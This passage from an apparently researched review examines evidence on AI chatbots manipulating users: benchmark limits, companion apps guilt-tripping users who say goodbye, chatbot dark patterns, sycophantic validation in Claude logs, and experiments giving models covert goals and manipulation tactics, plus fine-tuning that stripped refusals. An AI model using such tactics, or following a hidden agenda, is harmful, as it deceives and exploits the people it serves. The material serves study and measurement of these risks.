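| CogManip | Authority faking | None | False urgency |

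None of the five gives a rate at which models produce social proof.

### What a simulated user can show

A language model playing a customer has no real savings at risk. A paragraph in the prompt describes its personality, and its simulation of how an anxious person reacts to a deadline is based on its training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations could go differently.

This matters most when the score depends on the user's reaction. Yue and colleagues measured how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-point rise in authority faking went with a fall of 0.126 in this measure, and a one-point rise in false urgency with a fall of 0.037. They infer that faked authority is rare but highly harmful. The calculation compares 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and models that fake authority may also use other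 tactics more. The simulated user was GPT-4o, and people might react quite differently.

The choice of simulated user can also change which model looks most persuasive. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, the models encouraged two simulated users to eat less meat, one who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade. The models ranked differently with each user, with a rank correlation of −0.30 between the two rankings.

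Counting attempts avoids some of this, because a false deadline is in the text no matter who reads it. But the user's wording still affects what the model writes next. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in APE, GPT-4o's refusal rate as the persuader fell from 28% to 19% on the most harmful statements. Akbulut and colleagues recruited people in the UK, the US and India instead of simulating users.

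### Refusals and invitations to manipulate

PersuSafety scores strategies only on the tasks a model accepts, which can make a model that refuses more tasks look worse. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and uses false scarcity in 10 of the 20 it accepts, while another accepts all 100 and uses it in 30. The first would score 50% and the second 30%, even though the second used false scarcity in three times as many of the 100 tasks. The accepted tasks also differ from model to model, which makes it hard to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tactics with Mistral 7B's.

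The rate across all requests is the better guide to what a released model will do when asked to manipulate. The rate among accepted tasks matters if somebody gets past the refusals. Kowal and colleagues did so by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which cut its refusal rate from 9–39%, depending on the kind of harmful statement, to at most 2%.

Refusals can also be indirect. In another test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models had to write misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. The 91% could overstate its ability, since it may have gone along with the easier claims, but its low overall score doesn't show that it argues badly.

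A model's willingness to manipulate varies by task, which may be why manipulation tests disagree about which models are worst. The average rank correlation between the three manipulation tests with reliable scores was 0.03. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.055, from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested six models on six simulated tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a shopping assistant invents deadlines would have to test it on shopping tasks.

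The amount of manipulation a benchmark finds also depends on its prompts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* reports that its most extreme rates required explicitly permissive wording, which is not typical of instructions in real products. APE's prompt tells the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without that sentence and another describing the exercise as research, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the most harmful statements. Its attempts therefore did not depend on the dramatic wording, although the prompt still asked for persuasion.

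### How quickly the scores age

APE scores can go out of date quickly. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from FAR.AI, which developed the benchmark, reports that an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade after FAR.AI had told Google about the results. Kowal and colleagues later compared successive versions of Gemini Pro and found that the rate of attempts rose and fell with no steady trend. A score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" is therefore incomplete without the version and the date.

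The newest APE scores predate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The published DarkBench and PersuSafety scores cover no models released after 2024. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran 30 of PersuSafety's neutral scenarios on newer models, but they scored how persuasive the models were, so their results don't give a current rate for false scarcity or faked expertise.

The models used as simulated users and judges also become outdated. The version of *APE* that Inspect Evals packages for other researchers still uses GPT-4o in both roles by default. Keeping these models fixed makes old and new scores comparable, but a 2024 model then has to recognise persuasion attempts by much newer ones.

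Another problem is that developers can train on public prompts. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. That might improve the models, but a developer would then need new prompts to test whether the improvement extends beyond the benchmark's 660.

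## What has been observed in products people use

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, often try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of these apps. They found manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes in five of the apps and none in the sixth.

Unlike a benchmark, this kind of audit records what a finished product sends, including the effects of anything the company has added to the model. The companies behind the five apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which gives them a reason to keep people talking.

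### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since a user can close the app instead. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions. At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

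The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the users, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, starting a new conversation or account each time so that earlier chats would not affect the reply.

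Two of the researchers coded the replies and analysed only those on which they agreed. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.91 for Chai and at least 0.97 for the other apps, which is very high for judgements about manipulation. However, the coders had developed the categories from the same replies, and the team expected Flourish to do well, so it would be useful to have independent coders check the results.

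The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish had none in 200 replies, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The 37.4% average leaves out Flourish and weights the other five apps equally, regardless of how many users each has.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of the 374 manipulative replies |
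|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

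The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic. Fear of missing out appeared in the replies to 58 of the 1,000 goodbyes sent to the five apps, or 5.8%.

Of the six tactics, fear of missing out is the closest to manufactured urgency, because the user seems to lose something by leaving now. In one example, the chatbot says it took a selfie that day and asks if the user wants to see it. The message doesn't state a deadline, though, and the user could presumably see the selfie the next day.

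The other tactics don't offer the user anything. A premature-exit reply suggests it is too soon to go, and an emotional-neglect reply suggests leaving will hurt the chatbot. Pressure to respond makes the user feel they owe an answer. In the last two tactics, the chatbot replies as if the user couldn't leave or weren't leaving. The coding scheme had no category for authority appeals or social proof, so the audit gives no rate for either.

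Combining the two parts of the study gives a rough estimate of users' exposure. If people say goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and 37.4% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, then about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain one. But the figures for goodbyes come from other chatbots, and the simulated users had only four exchanges with their companions. A companion might respond differently to someone who has talked to it daily for a year.

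The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' prompts or from training, and whether the designers know about it. Character.ai also hosts characters that users have created, so a possessive reply there could come from the way a user wrote the character. The researchers suggest that Flourish produced none of these replies because its makers built it for wellbeing rather than retention. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and sold no premium add-ons at the time. Their explanation is plausible, but Flourish is only one app and may also differ from the others in its model or instructions.

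The replies date from before 24 May 2025, when the team used examples of them in an experiment. Any of the companies could have changed its app since then, and only repeating the audit would show whether the rates still hold.

### How long people stayed and what they thought of the app

De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Jessie, using GPT-4, to test whether the replies keep people chatting. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

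In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read an exchange in which a fictional app replied to a user's goodbye in one of these ways. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
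| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages sent after a fear-of-missing-out reply, and is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The difference in time was about 80 seconds.

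Part of the effect may come from leaving the conversation open, since "I want to say one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is, while "Goodbye and take care" ends the exchange. A third condition, in which Jessie had something useful to add, such as a reminder about an appointment the user had mentioned, would help separate manipulation from an ordinary reason to reply.

The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed after that message mainly out of curiosity. In the 50 continued conversations they read, every participant showed curiosity, often with replies such as "Sure what is it?" The result is weak evidence about deadlines because Jessie held back information and set no time limit.

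Enjoyment doesn't explain why participants stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, but left enjoyment at about 57. The effect was about as large after a five-minute chat, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

Many people who received the more forceful messages kept writing while trying to leave. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers coded, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 42.8% were polite about it. The restraint tactic drew the most hostile replies, including "Are you threatening me?" For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time. A tactic can therefore raise an app's message count by provoking complaints.

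When people rated the fictional app, restraint and emotional neglect made them much more likely to say they would stop using it and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that this tactic is especially tempting for companies because it keeps users longest and provokes the least backlash.

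That conclusion may not hold over months of use. The raters had read one exchange with an app they had never used, and someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may get tired of it.

### Sales and engagement messages in chatbot apps

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, examined a wider range of products for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. They collected dark patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other technology, and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. They looked for examples in media reports, published research and their own test conversations. The examples came from general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and from companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

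Joshi and colleagues catalogue patterns but do not report how often each occurs. For some, such as making users pay to avoid losing something they already have, they found no case in a chatbot and describe only what one might look like. They call fake social proof "common" but give only one product as an example.

Replika told users in its promotional text that "millions have already met their AI soulmates". Smaller text gave the total number of people who had joined as 10 million, which doesn't show how many of them found a soulmate. An audit of only the chatbot's replies would have missed the claim because it appeared in the promotional text.

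The catalogue includes limited-time offers under "pressured selling" but gives no example of a chatbot inventing a deadline. The closest cases involve restricted access, such as ChatGPT showing users how many interactions they had left with its better model and asking them to upgrade "to keep the conversation going". If the limit was real, the message was accurate, but OpenAI had set the limit that made the upgrade attractive. Whether this is manufactured urgency depends on whether "invented" includes real limits set by the seller.

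A Replika chatbot made a similar appeal in conversation when it sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user couldn't open them, it suggested that they might upgrade to the paid version together one day. Joshi and colleagues take the case from a complaint about the company and classify it as bait and switch. Because the sales message came from the companion, a user might have taken it as part of the relationship.

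Of the 37 patterns, the closest to an authority appeal are those in which a chatbot misrepresents what it is, for instance by implying that it is a licensed therapist, though none is called an authority appeal.

ChatGPT has used a hook much like Jessie's. In a screenshot, it ends a reply by hinting at further information and adding, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is." Joshi and colleagues compare these teasers to infinite scrolling on social media. The example shows that the tactic occurs outside companion apps, but we can't tell from one screenshot how often ChatGPT uses it.

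The catalogue also repeats a figure from the companion-app audit, that 21% of "the responses" implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. That figure is a percentage of the manipulative responses only. Of all the goodbyes sent to the five apps, 7.9% got such a reply.

### What conversation logs show

Chat logs come closest to showing what ordinary users encounter, because real people wrote their side of the conversation. The largest public collection is WildChat, which *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes as 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT models, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers could count persuasion techniques in it, but the results would describe old models and unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that people got free access on a site for machine-learning developers in return for sharing their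 chats, and that heavy users are over-represented.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values.

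The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to leave a partner.

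These figures don't measure how often Claude manipulated users, because a conversation could count if the user handed a decision to Claude without Claude pushing for it. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already thought. The next most common was false precision about things nobody could know, and outright fabrication was rare.

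Sharma and colleagues also measured "authority projection", which differs from an authority appeal in that the *user* treats the model as an authority, for example by telling it "you know better than me". Conversations with more authority projection also showed more signs that users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted, though the logs can't establish that deference caused this. Counting authority appeals may therefore miss some of the chatbot's influence, because a user who already regards it as an expert may accept its advice even if the reply cites no one.

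Claude models classified the conversations. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This test is lenient because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on any set with few severe cases. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The team found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations with Claude, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret sending a message have little reason to come back and tell Claude.

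In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of users and their willingness to confide in a chatbot may also have changed.

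Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings could encourage this behaviour without anyone intending it, which is one reason logs alone can't show whether an operator designed a tactic. The evidence that this happens is mixed, though. When the team tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses during training, the model did not strongly favour or discourage disempowering replies.

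### Shopping assistants

Claims that stock is low or that a product is popular seem most likely in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer buyers in an experimental shop, not a live one. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

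| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would have given about 20%. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference on its own, so the large increase came from the instruction to persuade. The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not differ significantly from one another.

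The sponsored books were chosen at random, so their quality alone can't explain the chatbot's success. Salvi and colleagues mention social proof as one technique such a chatbot could use, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After learning which books the shop had promoted, most of those who had wanted their book still chose it over the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group.

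An outside observer would have trouble repeating this comparison in a live shop. Salvi's team knew which books the chatbot was promoting because they had chosen them, but someone reading a real assistant's logs would need the operator's list of sponsors. Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can't tell whether a product recommendation reflects their own preferences, ordinary search results or a commercial arrangement.

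## Experiments in which a model is steered to manipulate

A language model with a hidden goal can move people towards that goal in a single conversation. Two experiments also tested whether telling the model to use manipulative techniques makes it more effective, and in both the instruction added little. In the larger experiment, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

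### How the Google DeepMind experiments worked

The team ran nine studies, one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. It assigned about a third of the participants at random to each of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to reach it.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had the covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.
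- Cards: participants turned over cards with short arguments on them and had no chatbot.

The goal was always to persuade the participant to take one side, such as supporting or opposing police use of live facial recognition. The cards were one-sided too. Participants who chatted had to complete at least five exchanges with the model. Everyone then gave a final rating and could choose to act on it. The table shows the US amounts.

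| Subject | What participants rated | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra $1 on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

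The policies were real proposals, but the researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and they told participants so at the end. In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window, which stopped them from looking up the non-profit.

Akbulut and colleagues scored belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started on a scale from 0 to 100. People who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. People who began neutral or already in agreement counted as persuaded if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. These thresholds discard some information about the size of the change, so a person who moved from 90 to 95 counted as persuaded but one who moved from 10 to 45 did not.

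### How often the model used manipulative cues

An LLM judge found at least one of the eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

Social conformity pressure and false urgency were not among the three most common cues, so each made up at most a quarter of the cues the judge found.

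The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the experiment has no figures for false urgency in conversations about investing, where one would most expect it. A false deadline might help persuade someone to make an investment, but it would rarely fit a debate about facial recognition.

Simulated conversations show more clearly what the goal alone does, because they include a condition in which the model only helped someone decide. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those responses, in 22.3% when the model had a covert goal, and in 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. Both steered rates are more than twice those with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the output. A benchmark with simulated users could therefore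 overestimate how often people would encounter such cues.

### What people believed and did afterwards

Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on finance and, to a lesser extent, on policy. On health it had a clear advantage on only one measure, and only under explicit steering. The percentages below come from the published counts, and the figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards.

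| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
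| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The largest odds ratio, 4.76, is for strengthened views on finance. Under explicit steering, 316 people strengthened their view and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The share of people who strengthened their view was 49% under explicit steering and 17% among the card readers, so it was about three times as high, although the odds were nearly five times as high.

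The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 3.65 to 6.21, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The ratio for donations under explicit steering is 1.25, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.58. Because that interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect on donations.

#### Strong and weak cards

The odds ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards were. Under explicit steering, a smaller share of people strengthened their view on finance (49%) than on policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance still has by far the highest odds ratio of the three, because its cards strengthened so few people's views. But among people who initially held the opposing view, the model did best on finance, where it persuaded 65% of them.

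Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, and suggest that their presentation may have helped. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with headlines such as "Worked in 2 hours!", while the finance cards gave analysts' views. Customer reviews are a classic form of social proof. One of the policy cards also used social proof, by citing a survey in which more Americans wanted to keep federal funding for public broadcasters than to end it. People who read the cards therefore saw some of the same persuasion techniques that researchers count in chatbot replies.

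#### Why the model did worse than the cards on health

In the health studies, 50% of participants strengthened their view under non-explicit steering, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The difference is barely statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.041).

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. Participants' ratings support this. They found the non-explicitly steered model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on policy, with average knowledge ratings of 2.78 and 4.32 on a five-point scale.

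With explicit steering, the health model received a higher rating for knowledge, 3.32, and changed more people's minds. The manipulative cues may have caused these increases, or the longer list of instructions may have given the model more to talk about. Counting the cues in the health conversations would help distinguish between these explanations.

#### What explicit steering added

The two AI conditions differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened views on finance, and both measures of belief on health. On policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative cue, but none of the four outcomes changed significantly. This result is the main evidence for the researchers' conclusion that how often a model manipulates (propensity) and how well the manipulation works (efficacy) need separate tests. They also found that some cues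 were associated with less persuasion and others with more.

The cues may still have had an effect. The percentage was higher under explicit steering for all twelve outcomes, although sometimes by a tiny margin. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people appear in several of them, but such a consistent pattern makes a small advantage plausible. For petitions, the difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2.4 to 5.5, calculated from the published counts. That interval includes an advantage of five points, which would matter a great deal to a political campaign.

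The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cues. The prompt for non-explicit steering left out the instruction to manipulate, but it also prohibited deception and invented information. Any advantage of explicit steering could therefore come from an appeal to fear or from a made-up fact.

### Comparing manipulation with a neutral assistant

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a group who talked to a chatbot that was simply trying to help them, which none of the DeepMind participants did. Its results therefore show how much worse people's choices were with a manipulative assistant than with an honest one.

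The researchers gave each of 233 participants three imaginary situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that didn't exist, an excessive one and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again.

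One agent was neutral and tried to benefit the user. A second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which people moved to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Agent | Financial: to a harmful option | Financial: to the best option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the best option |
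|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures from the table for two of the financial results, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim. The hidden aim increased harmful shifts by about 27 percentage points on the abstract's figures and about 33 on the table's, a large effect in both cases.

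Some people moved to harmful options even after talking to the neutral agent, especially in the financial situations. Without the neutral-agent group, manipulation might have appeared to cause all of the harmful shifts.

The list of strategies made no significant difference to people's decisions. This matches the DeepMind results on policy, but it is weaker evidence because there were only about 39 people for each agent in each kind of situation. With three decisions per person, an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Compared with the neutral agent, the agent with the list had a larger effect on financial ratings than the agent without it, but a smaller effect on emotional ratings.

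Even with a list of strategies available, the agent rarely chose urgency, which made up 3.0% of the strategies in financial conversations and 0.3% in emotional ones. It relied much more on pleasant approaches, and "pleasure induction" alone made up 29.8% and 45.8%, respectively. Diversion was the next most common of the strategies Sabour and colleagues compare, at 23.1% and 14.4%. Fabricated information was about twice as common in financial conversations (3.9%) as in emotional ones (1.9%), while guilt trips were more common in emotional ones.

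Urgency was ten times as common when the agent was selling something. Most products come with a plausible reason to hurry, such as a sale, but there usually isn't one when someone is deciding how to deal with a quarrel.

The strategy counts describe the agent that had the list. The agent with only a hidden aim could have used similar tactics without being told to, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did when given only a goal. This may be why the two manipulative agents had such similar results. If so, the experiment shows that the agent didn't need the list, but it may still have needed the tactics.

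Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial decisions (p = 0.03). They also discuss unemployment and trust in AI, but those associations did not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing many traits in a small sample is likely to produce one or two results around 0.03 by chance, so it would be premature to identify a vulnerable group from these data.

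### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to ask it about an invented fund, so *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) let 1,035 people in the US and the UK choose a question they might plausibly ask, such as "Should I start investing?" or "Can companies be trusted with my data?" Participants talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The statement for the investing question was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

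The model had one of six sets of instructions. Four gave it a hidden incentive, either harmful (for example, to increase the user's dependence on AI) or prosocial, and had it either use a profile of the participant or give generic replies. The other two made it a neutral assistant, again with or without the profile. The prosocial versions, which are unusual in this field, make it possible to study a model that manipulates people for their own good.

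At each turn, the software offered the manipulative model three tactics, chosen at random from three families, and the model could use one or none. The full list includes the three techniques that researchers in this field most often borrow from advertising: an authority tactic ("Leading researchers at Harvard..."), a bandwagon tactic for social proof, and a scarcity tactic that covers urgency.

Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. This average counts a person who moved ten points away from the model's goal the same as one who moved ten points towards it, and it includes people who talked to the neutral assistants, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The median change was close to zero, so apparently many people hardly moved and some moved a lot.

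A better measure of the effect is the odds ratio. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had 2.01 times the comparison group's odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", but an odds ratio of 2 usually means less than that. If 40% of the comparison group had moved towards the belief, for example, an odds ratio of 2.01 would mean that about 57% of the other group did, not 80%.

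The researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. The average change was 15.8 points, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Changes of this size were therefore not limited to one model, but neither figure separates manipulation from ordinary changes of mind.

#### Do manipulation detectors predict belief change?

Shen and colleagues then ran prompts from four earlier research projects over all the conversations to see if a judge's labels would predict how much people's ratings had changed. The labels mostly did not predict this. The correlation with the size of the change was −0.023 for whether the judge found any of PersuSafety's unethical strategies, and −0.022 for a general detector of mental manipulation. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had a significant correlation, and it was very weak, at 0.137.

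This result supports separating propensity from efficacy less strongly than it appears to, because the test was hard for a detector to pass. The researchers compared the labels with the size of the change in either direction. If a pushy reply persuades one user and annoys another, who moves the other way, both changes increase the average size, even though the manipulation worked only on the first user. Testing whether the labels predict movement towards the hidden goal would be more informative.

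Language models did better when asked to predict a person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, depending on the model. Adding the person's age, personality and other details didn't consistently help.

The predictions were still poor for individuals. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a root mean square error of about 20 points. Since the standard deviation of the actual changes was about 22 points, always guessing the average change would have been only slightly worse. Part of the correlation may come from the initial rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

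### Invented products, small stakes and paid participants

All of these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. A short conversation with a steered model changed what people said they believed or preferred. It is much less clear how large the effects would be outside an experiment.

People are probably easier to persuade about invented products. Participants had no prior opinion of the two invented funds in the DeepMind study, and no friend or newspaper could contradict what the model said about them. Someone choosing a real pension can compare sources and wait a week. The effects were smaller for real policies than for the invented funds, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

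Small stakes could make people more careless than they would be with their savings. In the DeepMind finance studies, participants who kept the extra dollar would end up with $2. Those who staked it would supposedly get $3 if their strategy did well in a replay of past markets and $1.50 if it did badly. The possible gain was twice the possible loss, so staking the dollar was a reasonable bet for anyone who didn't think a loss much more likely than a gain. More than half of the people who read the cards staked it.

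Another limitation of the staking measure is that participants staked the dollar on their own final split, whichever fund it favoured. The increase from 52% to 62% under explicit steering might therefore include people who ignored the model's advice but felt more confident after discussing the funds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation helped participants engage with the technical details, as a good financial adviser would.

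Participants were also paid to finish. Shen and colleagues paid $12 an hour for a session of about 20 minutes, or roughly $4. Someone at home who finds a chatbot pushy can close the window, but a paid participant has a reason to stay. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were testing and adjusted their ratings to please them.

Other features of the experiments could make the measured effects too small. Ethical rules prevent researchers from exposing people to serious harm, so Shen and colleagues left out dangerous topics, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress. A lonely user who has confided in the same assistant for months could also be easier to manipulate than someone using it for the first time. The biases work in both directions, and none of the experiments can show which is larger.

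Success in these experiments also doesn't always mean that the user was harmed. The DeepMind model sometimes had to argue for the steadier fund, which would be sensible advice for many savers. Sabour and colleagues defined certain options as harmful, but no participant bought a useless product or damaged a friendship. All three teams measured beliefs or choices right after the conversation, and Shen and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the changes would last hours, days or weeks.

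Results from one country may not apply to another. In the DeepMind experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. These tests combined the people who chatted with those who read the cards. If Indian participants donated more often in every condition, the tests would show a difference between countries even if the chatbot had the same effect everywhere. Participants in different countries also rated different policies and, in India, different funds. The results therefore don't establish that one population is easier to manipulate, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiments locally.

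### How Google uses the tests

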